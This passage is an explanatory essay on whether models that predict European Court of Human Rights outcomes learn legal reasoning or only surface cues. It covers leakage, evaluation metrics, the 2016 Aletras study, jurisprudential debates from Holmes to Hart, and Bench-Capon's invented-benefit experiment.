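# Legal reasoning or surface cues: what language models learn when they predict human rights judgments

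## The Court, its judgments and the prediction task

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, decides complaints, nearly all from individuals, that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention is a 1950 treaty in force since 1953, and its numbered Articles each protect a right. For example, Article 3 prohibits torture and degrading treatment, Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The Court publishes its judgments in an online database, HUDOC, in a fixed layout and with a clear result for each alleged breach, which makes them convenient for machine learning. Since 2016, researchers have trained models to predict the result from the text of the case. Many of these models score well, but researchers disagree about whether a good score means that a model has learned some of the law, or only traces of the result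 and drafting habits in the Court's text. Much of the disagreement is about which document a model receives, who wrote it and when.

### From application to judgment

A case starts with an application form. Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025), the applicant must state the facts, the alleged violations and the arguments for them, and how the application meets the admissibility criteria. The applicant may add up to 20 pages of further detail and must attach copies of the national decisions. According to the Court's public leaflet, *Your application to the ECHR*, the applicant must normally have tried the remedies available in the national courts first, and then has four months from the last national decision to post the application.

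In Strasbourg, a lawyer from the division that handles the state in question examines the file, which then goes to a single judge, a Committee of three judges or a Chamber of seven. A Grand Chamber of seventeen hears a small number of cases at a later stage, usually because they raise a serious question about what the Convention means. Most applications end with the single judge, who can declare an application inadmissible when the papers alone show that it fails the criteria, for instance because it came too late. That decision is final. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016), the first systematic study of the prediction task, cites the Court's figures for 2015. Single judges rejected or struck out some 78,700 applications, Committees about 4,100 and Chambers 900, while the Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits.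 Most single-judge decisions never appear in HUDOC, so the models learn from a small and unusual subset of the complaints people send.

If a complaint looks serious enough and does not merely repeat an issue the Court has settled many times, the Court notifies the government of it. This step, called communication, produces a document that matters a great deal for prediction. Researchers call this document the communicated case. It summarises the facts as the applicant describes them, then lists the Court's questions to the state. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues give an example in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* from a Hungarian case of 2014, in which the Court asked whether the applicants had suffered inhuman or degrading treatment "on account of their cramped prison conditions". The Court publishes these documents online, often years before it gives judgment.

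The government then normally has sixteen weeks to send written observations and the applicant has six weeks to reply, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Information to applicants* (2019). Hearings are rare, at about 30 a year. After the written exchange, the Court usually considers admissibility and merits together, and if it finds the complaint admissible, it proceeds straight to a judgment.

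The Rules of Court specify what a judgment must contain, and judgments usually have four parts. The procedure section describes how the case proceeded in Strasbourg. The facts section covers the events, the proceedings in the national courts and the relevant domestic law. The section headed "The law" sets out the parties' submissions and then the Court's own reasons on each alleged violation. The operative provisions state the result. The usual input to a model is the facts section, because the operative provisions contain the answer and the Court's reasons reveal it almost as plainly.

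Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that Court staff draft the facts section while the proceedings run and finalise it only after the Court has settled the outcome. By then the staff have the government's account as well as the applicant's. The section is therefore not a neutral record that existed before the case. For this reason, Medvedeva and colleagues distinguish two tasks that the literature had grouped together as "prediction". Outcome classification assigns a result to a case from text written after the result was known. Outcome forecasting uses text that existed before the decision, such as a communicated case, and has proved harder.

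### How the Court reasons under Article 10

The Court's method of reasoning on the merits varies by Article. Article 10 is a useful example because its text states the conditions. Its first paragraph grants freedom of expression, and its second permits restrictions that are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" to protect certain listed interests. The European Court of Human Rights stresses in its guide to the Article that these exceptions must be read strictly and that the state must convincingly establish the need for a restriction. The conditions are cumulative, so a restriction that fails any one of them breaches the Article (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2023).

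The Court first asks whether there was an interference with expression. Interferences include criminal convictions, the confiscation of a publication, orders to reveal a journalist's source and awards of damages, even symbolic ones. If there was no interference, the inquiry normally ends with no violation, though cases about a state's failure to protect speech take a different route. If there was an interference, the Court next asks whether the law prescribed it. The measure needs a basis in domestic law, and that law must be accessible and foreseeable in its effects, with safeguards against abuse. Third, the interference must have pursued a legitimate aim from the Article's list, which includes national security, the prevention of disorder or crime, and the reputation or rights of others. An interference that fails either the second or the third test is a violation, and the Court need not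 go on.

The fourth step, necessity in a democratic society, calls for the most judgment. The Court asks whether there was a pressing social need, whether a milder measure would have achieved the aim, and whether the national authorities gave relevant and sufficient reasons. This is a test of proportionality, meaning whether the aim justifies the restriction. States have some discretion in judging this, known as the margin of appreciation, but *Freedom of Expression* (Tubić, 2026) observes that it narrows when the speech is political or of public interest. The Court finds a violation unless the restriction was necessary.

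*Tergek v. Türkiye*, from April 2025, illustrates these steps and is among the cases that Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) used to test a language model in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. A Turkish prison withheld 61 pages of internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had sent him. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises and material for a course in real-estate management. Withholding them interfered with his freedom to receive information. Neither side disputed that the interference had a basis in Turkish law, and prison security falls under the Article's aim of preventing disorder or crime. The remaining question was whether the interference was necessary. The Court accepted that outsiders could hide messages in large bundles of printouts and that checking every page would place an unreasonable burden on staff, so it held the measure proportionate. It also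 distinguished printouts from officially published books and periodicals, so a case with nearly the same vocabulary might well have ended differently.

### What the models predict

Researchers have set models several tasks on this material. Santosh and colleagues separate four of them.

| Task | The model receives | The model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | Facts | Whether the Court found a violation of at least one Article |
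| Allegation | Facts | Which Articles the applicant invoked |
| Violated Articles | Facts | Which Articles the Court found violated |
| Violation given the allegation | Facts and the Articles invoked | Which of those Articles, if any, the Court found violated |

The four demand very different amounts of law. Predicting the allegation comes close to sorting texts by topic, since a story about government surveillance points to the right to private life whatever the merits of the complaint. Medvedeva and colleagues doubt that this kind of prediction has much practical use, because the application itself names the Articles. Predicting the violated Articles mixes topic with outcome. The Court hardly ever finds a violation of an Article that nobody invoked, so for any given Article the probability splits, very nearly, into two factors:

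P(violated | facts) = P(alleged | facts) × P(violated | alleged, facts)

A model can predict the product well by identifying the topic, which gives the first factor, and using the Article's past violation rate as a constant for the second. Santosh and colleagues found that this rate is very high for some Articles, so they introduced the fourth task, in which the model is given the allegations and predicts only the second factor. This is also closer to the position of the judges, who know what the applicant has alleged.

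The "no violation" label also covers different cases in different studies. In the dataset that Santosh and colleagues used for the any-violation task, it includes inadmissible cases, although the Court had not examined the merits of those complaints. Medvedeva and colleagues also count some inadmissible cases as "no violation", but they aim to include only those that the Court rejected on their substance, which they regard as clearer examples of no violation. That choice is easier to defend, because rejecting an application for being late gives no information about whether the state breached a right.

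Three kinds of model appear in this literature. The simplest counts words. Aletras and colleagues took the 2,000 most frequent n-grams (runs of one to four consecutive words) and represented each text by how often each n-gram occurs in it. A linear support vector machine (SVM) then learns a weight for each n-gram from decided cases. To classify a new case, it multiplies each frequency by its weight, adds up the products, and returns "violation" or "no violation" depending on which side of a threshold the total falls. BERT, a neural network, instead represents each word based on the words around it. Its developers pre-trained it on large amounts of text, and researchers fine-tune it by continuing the training on decided cases until its output matches the known results. Standard BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the facts sections in the data of Medvedeva and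 colleagues average about 2,000 words. A hierarchical version can process longer texts by encoding each paragraph separately and then combining them, though the one Medvedeva and colleagues used still covered only the first eight paragraphs, at 128 tokens each. A prompted large language model needs no training on labelled cases. The user supplies instructions and the facts, and the model generates its answer as text, which can include reasons, whereas the SVM and BERT produce only a label. Raina and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for an assessment of up to 1,000 words, in titled paragraphs with references to the facts, and for a separate yes or no on whether there was a violation.

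### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It can mislead when one outcome is more common than the other, so it is usually compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. For example, Medvedeva and colleagues tested their models on 540 cases decided in 2019, 311 with a violation and 229 without. Always predicting "violation" would be right in 311 of them, an accuracy of 58%.

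Macro-F1 gives a low score to a model that always answers "violation". It is the average of the F1 scores for each outcome. F1 combines precision (the share of cases given a label that actually have that outcome) and recall (the share of cases with that outcome that were given the label). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low value for either lowers the score. For "violation", the constant answer has a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.73. The model never predicts "no violation", so its F1 for that outcome is 0, and its macro-F1 is about 0.37. A fair coin toss would score higher, at about 0.50, despite its lower accuracy.

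Accuracies from different studies are not directly comparable because the baseline depends on the mix of outcomes in the data. Aletras and colleagues balanced their cases so that half were violations, which puts the baseline at 50%. Among the 22 Article 10 cases on which Raina and colleagues report results, 77% ended in a violation, so always predicting a violation would achieve 77% accuracy, a score that would be a strong result on the balanced set.

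### Leakage, surface cues and reasons

Even a model that clearly beats the baseline leaves three questions open, and the debate about these systems often runs them together.

One question is whether the input leaks the outcome. Leakage is information in the text that reveals the result and would not have been available before judgment, such as a choice of facts that already favours the winning side. Because leakage is a property of the document, it can inflate the score of any model that receives it. Testing for leakage means comparing text from before the decision with text from after it, preferably for the same cases.

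Even with clean input, a model may also use surface cues, which are features of the text that correlate with the outcome but have no legal bearing on it. For example, a communicated case can reveal which state is the respondent, and some states have a long record of violating particular rights. Santosh and colleagues treat the respondent state as a distraction to remove, since no judge should find a violation because of which government is accused. Medvedeva and colleagues keep it because judges know it too and it helps a forecast. That is sensible for someone who only wants the forecast, but accuracy that comes from the name of the country is not evidence that a model has learned what the Convention requires.

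The last question is whether the model applies norms as reasons. A model might work from clean input, rely on the passages a lawyer would mark, and still only repeat the outcome of the most similar past case. To reason as the Court did in *Tergek*, it would have to treat the burden on prison staff as a reason to withhold the printouts, and weigh it against what the prisoner lost. Whether the prediction is correct does not settle this question. Raina and colleagues point out that a sound analysis can also end in a wrong prediction, because the case was ambiguous or the model lacked information the judges had. In *Tergek*, that information included the parties' submissions, from which the Court knew that nobody contested the legal basis.

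## The case that predicting outcomes captures part of the law

Some lawyers and legal theorists hold that anyone who can reliably predict a court's decisions already knows part of the law, even without knowing the reasons for them. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in 1897 that the object of legal study is prediction. He made the argument in *The Path of the Law*, a speech at Boston University's law school that became one of the most cited works in American legal thought.

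### Law as prophecy

Holmes said that people pay lawyers to find out when the state will use its power against them. To separate this question from morality, he asked his audience to think like a "bad man", who cares nothing for ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a man wants to know what the courts are likely to do, and has no interest in the axioms from which a legal duty supposedly follows. Holmes largely agreed with him, and defined the law as the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". On this account, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or failing to do certain things.

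Holmes also thought a fact was relevant only if it would change the result. A lawyer does not mention that his client wore a white hat when he signed a contract, since no court would decide differently because of the hat. Researchers can apply the same test to a model. Its prediction should change when they alter a legally important detail but not when they alter an unimportant one. However, if judges did respond to hats, an accurate prediction would have to take hats into account, and Holmes's definition would seem to make them part of the law. Calling the hat irrelevant would then require some standard other than what courts do.

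The most persuasive part of Holmes's essay, for human rights law at least, concerns the reasons judges give. Holmes thought that a judge can put any conclusion into logical form, but that the conclusion rests on a judgment, often unconscious, about the relative importance of competing interests. Judges have to weigh interests in this way when they apply proportionality. If they cannot fully state how they do it, a large record of their decisions might reveal it better than their opinions do. Holmes expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". But he did not think prediction was enough. He also wrote that a body of law is more rational when each rule refers explicitly to an end that it serves, and a forecast without reasons does not help make the law more rational in this way.

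The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s were also interested in what courts actually do. Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, finds that they all claimed judges respond primarily to the facts when deciding cases. He rejects the popular version of realism, in which judges simply follow their personal tastes, and attributes it to one extreme member of the group, Jerome Frank. The distinction matters for prediction because judges' shared responses to facts will produce patterns across many cases. Leiter also reads the realists as describing how judges decide, not defining the word "law", so he thinks their claim survives the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's objections to defining law in terms of prediction.

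The realist Karl Llewellyn hoped in 1931 that large quantitative studies of facts and outcomes would make legal predictions more certain, though he knew of no published results (Miles and Sunstein, *The New Legal Realism*, 2008). Machine learning now makes such studies easy to run, and in *On the path to AI* (2020), Grant and Wischik explain the parallel with Holmes. Each decided case can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its characteristics on the horizontal axis and its outcome on the vertical axis. A smooth curve fitted through the points then gives a likely outcome for a new case. A real system does the same in many more dimensions. Grant and Wischik caution that the curve is not a rule and that it fits badly where the data are noisy. They add that fitting it involves no thought, whereas people do law by thinking.

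In *The Legal Singularity*, a University of Toronto article about a book he wrote with Abdi Aidid, law professor Benjamin Alarie recalls noticing that law is ultimately about prediction, which is what machine learning does. He and Aidid have a more ambitious expectation, that machine-learning tools will bring a "functional 'completeness' of law", in which people can know their rights and obligations in real time. Alarie co-founded a company that sells legal prediction software, so he has a commercial interest in their being right.

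### The 2016 experiment

Aletras and colleagues, whose team included a legal scholar, ran the kind of study Llewellyn had wanted on the Strasbourg Court. They collected English-language cases under Article 3, Article 6 and Article 8, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. For each Article they kept every case with the rarer outcome and drew an equal number at random from the rest, which left 250 cases for Article 3, 80 for Article 6 and 254 for Article 8. They deleted the operative provisions and a standard list of very common words. That list includes "not", so their models could use only other words to distinguish an investigation that took place from one that did not.

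Besides n-grams, the models used what the team called topics. Each n-gram has a list of numbers, its frequency in each case. For two n-grams with lists **a** and **b**, the team computed the cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

This value is close to 1 when the two n-grams occur in the same cases in similar proportions. A clustering algorithm then assigned each n-gram to exactly one of 30 groups. This reduced the description of each case from 2,000 numbers to 30, lowering the risk that a model trained on a few hundred texts will fit chance patterns in the data.

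The team trained a linear support vector machine for each Article and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the cases into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They chose the model's settings using a different Article's cases. The table gives the mean accuracies they published before a later correction to the data. Random guessing would be right half the time. "Circumstances" is the part of the facts section that tells the applicant's story.

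| Input | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full case | 70% | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| Procedure | 67% | 81% | 71% | 73% |
| Circumstances | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Relevant domestic law | 68% | 78% | 72% | 73% |
| Facts (circumstances and relevant law) | 70% | 80% | 68% | 73% |
| The law | 56% | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Topics and circumstances | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

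The best combination was right 79% of the time on average, well above chance for such a crude method. This figure made the study known. The team did not propose an automatic judge. Aletras told Legal Futures' *The robot judge* that lawyers and judges might use such a tool to find patterns quickly and flag the cases most likely to be violations.

Small differences in the table mean little. Each Article 6 test set had only eight cases, so one case moved its score by 12.5 percentage points, and sampling error on the means is around two points. The circumstances may not actually predict outcomes better than the procedure section. But the gap between these two and the law section is too large to put down to chance, and the team based their interpretation on that gap.

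### What the section scores say about judges

Aletras and colleagues relate their results to an old dispute in legal theory. Formalists hold that the law settles cases rationally, by deduction from rules or, where the rules are not enough, by more complex legal reasoning. Realists hold that the rules often fail to settle the cases that reach higher courts, and that judges in those cases respond mainly to the facts. The circumstances section predicted outcomes better than the law section, which fits the realist account if the circumstances stand in for non-legal facts and the law section for legal reasons. Aletras and colleagues claimed only that their results lend "some support" to that account.

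The results seem to give little support to the realist reading, because a formalist also expects outcomes to vary with the facts. The rule against torture is the same in every Article 3 case, so it cannot explain why one applicant wins and another loses. A judge who applied it with perfect consistency would produce results that a model could predict from the facts alone. The procedure section also fits the realist reading poorly, because on that reading judges respond to the story of what happened to the applicant. According to the team, the section holds only general details, such as the applicant's name or country of origin and the course of the proceedings, yet the model predicted outcomes from it with 73% accuracy.

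The low score for the law section is also suspicious, because the Court's reasons normally reveal the result and a classifier that reads them should do very well. Aletras and colleagues report that many of their cases had no law section: 162 under Article 3, 52 under Article 6 and 146 under Article 8. They explain that the Court found these cases inadmissible, and that they counted them as no violation. This cannot be the whole explanation. Only 125 of the Article 3 cases ended without a violation, so at least 37 of the 162 must have been violations. If the other 125 were all the non-violations, the rule "no law section, no violation" would have been right in 213 of the 250 cases, or 85%, while the model's accuracy was 56%. It is more likely that the sections were missing from cases of both kinds, perhaps because the software that split up the judgments failed to find them. Aletras and colleagues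 themselves warned that the missing sections seriously weaken the comparison.

They gave other caveats too. The Court itself writes the account of the circumstances, so the text is not a neutral statement of the facts. They simplified the dispute, and a sophisticated formalist could reconcile the results with formalism. The cases that reach judgment are also a selected set, because national courts have already ruled on them and Strasbourg has filtered out most applications. Those that remain may be the ones in which competent lawyers already regard the rules as indeterminate. Judges might then react to the facts in these cases and still follow the rules in the thousands of clearer ones.

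This selection argument is reasonable, but it does not describe all the data. A Committee can give judgment on the merits when well-established case law covers the issue, so some published judgments are easy cases. The team labelled the topics that most strongly indicated a violation of Article 6 as concerning the failure to enforce domestic judgments and proceedings that took too long. Such complaints often raise an issue the Court has settled many times.

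### Do the topics match the case law?

A stronger argument for the view comes from what the models learned. A linear model gives each topic a weight, which is positive if the topic points towards a violation and negative if it points away. The team could therefore list the most influential topics and compare them with legal knowledge. Under Article 3, a topic containing "prison", "overcrowding" and "food" had a weight of +11.7. A topic about long prison sentences had a weight of −17.4, which fits the Court's usual position that a long sentence is not in itself inhuman treatment. The team cites *Kafkaris v. Cyprus*, among other cases, for that position. Under Article 8, topics about social policy and migration counted against a violation, and the Court does tend to leave states wide discretion over social policy. The models had been given no legal doctrine, and Aletras and colleagues concluded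 that the topics independently reflected established trends.

The match is convincing for these examples but less so elsewhere, partly because the team wrote the labels by hand, and a label can make a list of words look more coherent than it is. One of the Article 6 topics labelled as concerning enforcement and delay begins with "court", "applicant", "article", "judgment", "case" and "law", words that would fit almost any judgment. An Article 8 topic with a weight of +12.2, labelled "Unlawful limitation clauses", consists largely of fragments of the Article's second paragraph. The Court quotes that paragraph whether or not it finds a violation, so the topic may only identify cases in which the Court examined the merits.

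The team also noticed that a topic involving killings counted against a violation of Article 3 for a procedural reason. The main complaint in those cases was under Article 2, the right to life, and once the Court has dealt with that, it rarely examines Article 3 separately. The model had picked up a real regularity in how the Court works, one that Holmes's bad man would want to know about, but it has no bearing on whether the treatment was inhuman.

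### Why the facts section might be a fair substitute

All of this work used text that the Court wrote. Aletras and colleagues had no access to applications or to the parties' briefs, so their main claim was that the method could predict outcomes from those documents if the published text is similar enough to them. They gave three reasons for considering the circumstances section a reasonable, if crude, substitute.

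1. The Court has limited powers to find facts and usually defers to the account of the national courts, which more than one decision-maker has already checked.
2. The Court cannot openly admit bias, so it has to present the facts in a way that at least looks neutral, and it is unlikely to leave out a crucial event.
3. The parties seldom dispute the facts as the Court states them. They argue about whether those facts amount to a violation.

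Researchers could test the Court's deference to national courts by comparing its account of the circumstances with the national judgments in the same case and measuring how much it added, dropped or reworded. They could also count how often the parties dispute the facts, which the team judged from what they called a cursory examination of many cases. The frequency of such disputes probably differs by Article. In the team's own Article 3 model, one of the strongest signs of no violation was a topic they labelled "Issues of Proof", which suggests that the parties often dispute what happened in cases of alleged ill-treatment.

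The argument from neutrality is harder to test as stated, because it concerns what a court can safely admit. It also addresses only open bias. A summary can be accurate, look impartial and satisfy both parties, yet still give four paragraphs to the facts that turned out to matter and one line to the rest. The team accepted that their reasons do not rule out such indirect bias. A test for leakage would show whether this bias inflates the scores.

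### The argument in three premises

Put as generally as possible, the case for the prediction view runs as follows:

1. The outcomes of cases depend on legally relevant facts.
2. The text given to the model carries those facts.
3. If the model succeeds on cases it has not seen, it has learned how outcomes depend on those facts.

The model would then have learned part of the law, since much of what a lawyer knows is which facts lead to which results.

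The safest premise is that outcomes depend on legally relevant facts, since formalists and realists can both accept it. It fails to the extent that outcomes also depend on other things, such as how well the parties argued or which judges sat. How outcomes depend on these facts can also change as the Court develops its case law. Ten-fold cross-validation does not detect this change, because cases are assigned to folds regardless of date and a model may learn from later cases to "predict" earlier ones.

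A case summary may omit evidence or submissions that decided the case. This lowers accuracy, so a modest score may underrate what a model could do with the full file. A summary may also leak the outcome, which is worse for the argument because it raises the score without the model learning any law.

The weakest step is the inference that a model has learned some law because it predicts outcomes successfully. Success on unseen cases rules out pure memorisation and shows that the model found some regularity that holds beyond its training data. But the unseen cases come from the same court, with the same drafting habits and mix of complaints, so any regularity in that material could produce the success. The word "ukraine" appears in the topic that most strongly indicated a violation of Article 3, and "netherlands" in the topic that most strongly indicated no violation of Article 8. A model could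 also learn only that prison complaints usually succeed and deportation complaints usually fail. A lawyer's first estimate might be the same, and a defender of the view can fairly call that knowledge of the law. But a lawyer then asks how this deportation differs from the usual one. Aletras and colleagues found that their models erred mostly where a case closely resembled others with the opposite outcome, which is where that further question matters most.

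### A more modest version

Few researchers now treat a high score on published judgments as enough to show that a model has learned the law. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) argue more narrowly that shortcuts do not explain all of a model's performance. They studied claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as dismissal and discrimination. They accept that models exploit phrases that reveal the outcome whenever these are available, but performance hardly fell when they removed the phrases they had identified before training. They also say that outscoring legal experts on the same summaries does not show that a model is better at legal reasoning. They think researchers can keep using published judgments if they treat them as possibly contaminated and check them for such phrases.

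This position is much easier to defend than Holmes's definition or Alarie's hopes for a complete law. It requires only that the text of a case contain some information about the result besides the phrases that give it away, and that a model can find that information. It is less clear how much of that information reflects the law. Watson and colleagues sometimes call it "useful predictive signal" and sometimes "genuine legal signals", and their evidence supports the first description better. Removing the phrases that reveal an outcome leaves everything else that correlates with it, including the type of claim, and some types of claim may succeed more often than others.

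## The case that correct outcomes do not show legal reasoning

Critics of the prediction view argue that even a perfect forecast of a court's decisions would be incomplete, because people use legal rules as reasons and a forecast contains no reasons. Some also argue that a high score is weak evidence that a model has learned what a rule requires, and experiments on small neural networks support them. A defender of prediction can accept the first argument and still say that a good model has learned which facts lead to which results. The experiments are a bigger problem for the defender, because they cast doubt on whether success on unseen cases shows that a model has learned this.

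### Rules as reasons

The classic version of the philosophical argument comes from Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), which distinguishes two points of view on a group's rules. An observer who records that people follow the rules, without accepting them himself, takes the external point of view. A member who accepts the rules and uses them to guide his conduct takes the internal point of view.

Traffic lights illustrate the difference between predicting behaviour and having a reason for it. Someone who watches a junction for long enough can predict that cars will stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the red light as a sign that drivers are about to stop, while the drivers treat it as a signal that gives them a reason to stop. If a car drives through, the observer has made a wrong prediction, but the other drivers have grounds to criticise its driver.

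Hart's main objection to defining legal duties as predictions, as Holmes did, is that the definition leaves out the justification for a sanction. When someone breaks a rule, the breach is a reason to predict that a court will impose a sanction, but it also justifies the court in imposing it.

Hart also has a simpler objection. If "he has a duty to report for military service" meant "he will probably suffer if he does not", it would be a contradiction to say that a man has this duty but runs no risk because he has bribed the police. Yet people say such things and understand them. Hart accepts that duties and sanctions usually go together in a working legal system. A model that tracked duties and a model that tracked only the chance of a sanction would therefore give the same answer most of the time, which makes it hard to infer legal knowledge from an accuracy score.

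Prediction is even less help to the person who has to decide. *What Is Law?*, in First Things, points out that telling a judge the law is a prediction of his own ruling does not help him with a disputed question of law. He wants to know which side the law supports. Hart compares saying "It is the law that …" to calling "Out" or "Goal" in a game, where the caller applies the rules to what has just happened rather than predicting the score.

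### Predicting a decision and making one

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, make a related criticism of the 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues. They call such research "behaviorism" because they think it treats a judge as the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated the mind, as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. They compare it to forecasting storms over Lake Ontario. A program with records of 10,000 past storm clouds may predict the next one's path better than a trained meteorologist without those records, and it doesn't need to understand the atmosphere. In this approach, they write, "persuasion is passé; what matters is prediction". But much of a lawyer's work is arguing with judges, which has no equivalent in storm forecasting.

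Pasquale and Cashwell also object to the features used in the 2016 study, which were word counts and groups of words that nobody had sorted in the way a judge would sort precedents. The most predictive topic for Article 8 prominently included "son", "result" and "russian". If a court used such a model to decide which applications to examine first, it might put complaints about sons ahead of complaints about daughters, or Russians ahead of Poles. They regard this as a threat to due process, which entitles each person to a hearing on the merits of their own case.

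They are less convincing when they compare the study's 79% accuracy to a chance correlation. With enough data on the judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons, they say, researchers might also find variables that beat a coin toss by 29 percentage points. Researchers could find such variables in cases they had already examined, but a chance pattern rarely holds up on cases kept out of training, and Aletras and colleagues tested their models on such cases. A more serious possibility is a pattern that holds up but has nothing to do with the merits. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, mention a model that got 70% of US Supreme Court decisions right from information that no lawyer could cite as a reason for the result, such as the kind of case, the date of the decision and which lower court had ruled before.

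Bex and Prakken, who work on artificial intelligence and law in the Netherlands, ask whether a prediction should matter to a judge who has a case to decide. They point out that "correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision", because a forecast counts as correct even when the decision it matches was wrong in law. They also reject an analogy with medicine, in which a judge should perhaps consult a good predictor just as an oncologist should consult an algorithm that recognises skin cancer better than oncologists do. They reply that the oncologist and the algorithm perform the same task, and a microscope can show which of them was right. A judge decides a case, whereas a predictor estimates what a judge would decide, so it makes no sense to say that the predictor outperforms the judge.

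Their other argument is that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a prediction is right in a particular case. Suppose a predictor gets all of 70 clear cases right but only 10 of 30 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy on the hard cases is only 33%. To know which figure applies, a judge has to work out whether the case is hard, which means thinking about its particulars, as judges do anyway. Bex and Prakken illustrate the point with an urn that contains 80% red balls and 20% blue. Someone who knows only this should expect to draw a red ball, but someone who also knows that the blue balls went in last and that nobody stirred them should expect a blue one from the top.

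This argument works well against a judge who treats the prediction as the normal answer and departs from it only in special circumstances. It proves less about everyone else than Bex and Prakken suggest. A prospective applicant who knows little about Strasbourg has no better information than the 80% figure, and even an expert can treat a forecast as one piece of evidence among several about what colleagues would do. But the forecast cannot be a judge's reason for a decision. If every judge followed the same predictor, its accuracy would rise to 100% regardless of the quality of the decisions.

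Bex and Prakken conclude that only a predictor's explanations could be useful to judges. Some older systems give explanations in legal terms. They represent a case by factors that lawyers consider relevant and produce arguments from precedents. Two of them reached accuracies of 88% and 92% on American trade-secret cases. But a person has to identify the factors first, and models that work from raw text were supposed to make this unnecessary.

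### What a lawyer's advice contains

Lawyers forecast outcomes for their clients, as Holmes said, but their forecasts are very different from a label. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, a survey of 171 papers, describe how lawyers qualify their advice. The law might change, the court might interpret it differently or reject the client's account of the facts, and new issues might come up during the proceedings. Lawyers rarely tell a client simply that he will win or lose, and they rarely put a number on their confidence. Medvedeva and McBride do not see this as a failure to predict, because law can adapt and lawyers help to develop it.

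A lawyer advising the prisoner in *Tergek*, for example, could have told him that the case would probably depend on whether checking 61 pages was too much to ask of the staff, and that a claim over books would be stronger than one over printouts. The label "no violation" is correct but leaves out this advice, including the point about books, which the prisoner could have acted on.

Advice of this kind links the facts and the law to a conclusion. Medvedeva and McBride say that for most uses a system's explanations must do the same, concern future judgments, and have been evaluated for soundness. In 2023 they knew of no system that met all three requirements. Many systems highlighted the words or paragraphs that contributed most to a prediction, which shows what affected the output but not why it should matter in law. Others generated reasoning as text, as GPT-5.4 did in the 2026 test by Raina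 and colleagues. How much explanation people need depends on who they are. A lawyer can supply the reasons for a bare prediction, but an applicant without a lawyer can hardly make sense of one.

### An invented benefit with a known rule

The critics' arguments so far would apply even to a model that had learned exactly which facts lead to which outcomes. Bench-Capon (1993), a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, tested whether good performance is evidence that a model has learned this. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, he trained networks on a legal problem whose rule he had written himself. "Open texture" is Hart's term for the way a general rule leaves its application to some cases unsettled. Verheij, who later helped repeat the experiment, describes the underlying question as whether one can learn the rationale of decisions in a field with open texture from decided cases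 alone.

Bench-Capon chose an invented problem because in a poorly understood area of law nobody can check whether a network has found the right rule. His problem was a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The person is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The person paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
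3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
5. The person has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

In the age and distance conditions, one fact changes the significance of another. Gender matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. A long journey counts against the visitor of an in-patient and in favour of the visitor of an out-patient. A model that adds up a separate weight for each fact cannot represent the distance condition at all. The linear models of Aletras and colleagues have the same limitation, unless a single feature combines the interacting facts.

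Each network received 64 numbers per case. Twelve described the facts that the conditions depended on, and the other 52 were noise with no effect on eligibility. The networks passed these numbers through one, two or three hidden layers of nodes to a single output, where 1 meant eligible and 0 meant not eligible. Training adjusted the connections between nodes until the outputs were close enough to the right answers. Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. Bench-Capon divided the ineligible cases into six equal groups, built each group to fail a different condition, and filled in the other facts at random, so most ineligible cases failed several conditions.

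The networks decided 98.75% to 99.25% of 2,000 new cases correctly. Bench-Capon then constructed cases that met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 for men and women. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 throughout, so they would have granted a pensioner's benefit to children. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and gender, but it set the age thresholds far too low, and 15 years apart for men and women instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on the general test. All three networks treated the condition on patient status and distance as satisfied in every case, so none had learned it.

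### How a high score hides a missing condition

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A person is eligible only if six conditions all hold, and each condition holds with probability one half, independently of the others. Only one of the 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations therefore makes a person eligible. Half of the test set consists of eligible cases, and the other half is drawn evenly from the 63 ineligible combinations.

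Consider a model that has learned five of the conditions perfectly and ignores the sixth. It gets every eligible case right. It also rejects an ineligible case whenever any of the five conditions fails, which covers 62 of the 63 combinations. It makes a mistake only when the sixth condition is the only one that fails. Its accuracy is

½ × 1 + ½ × 62/63 = 99.2%

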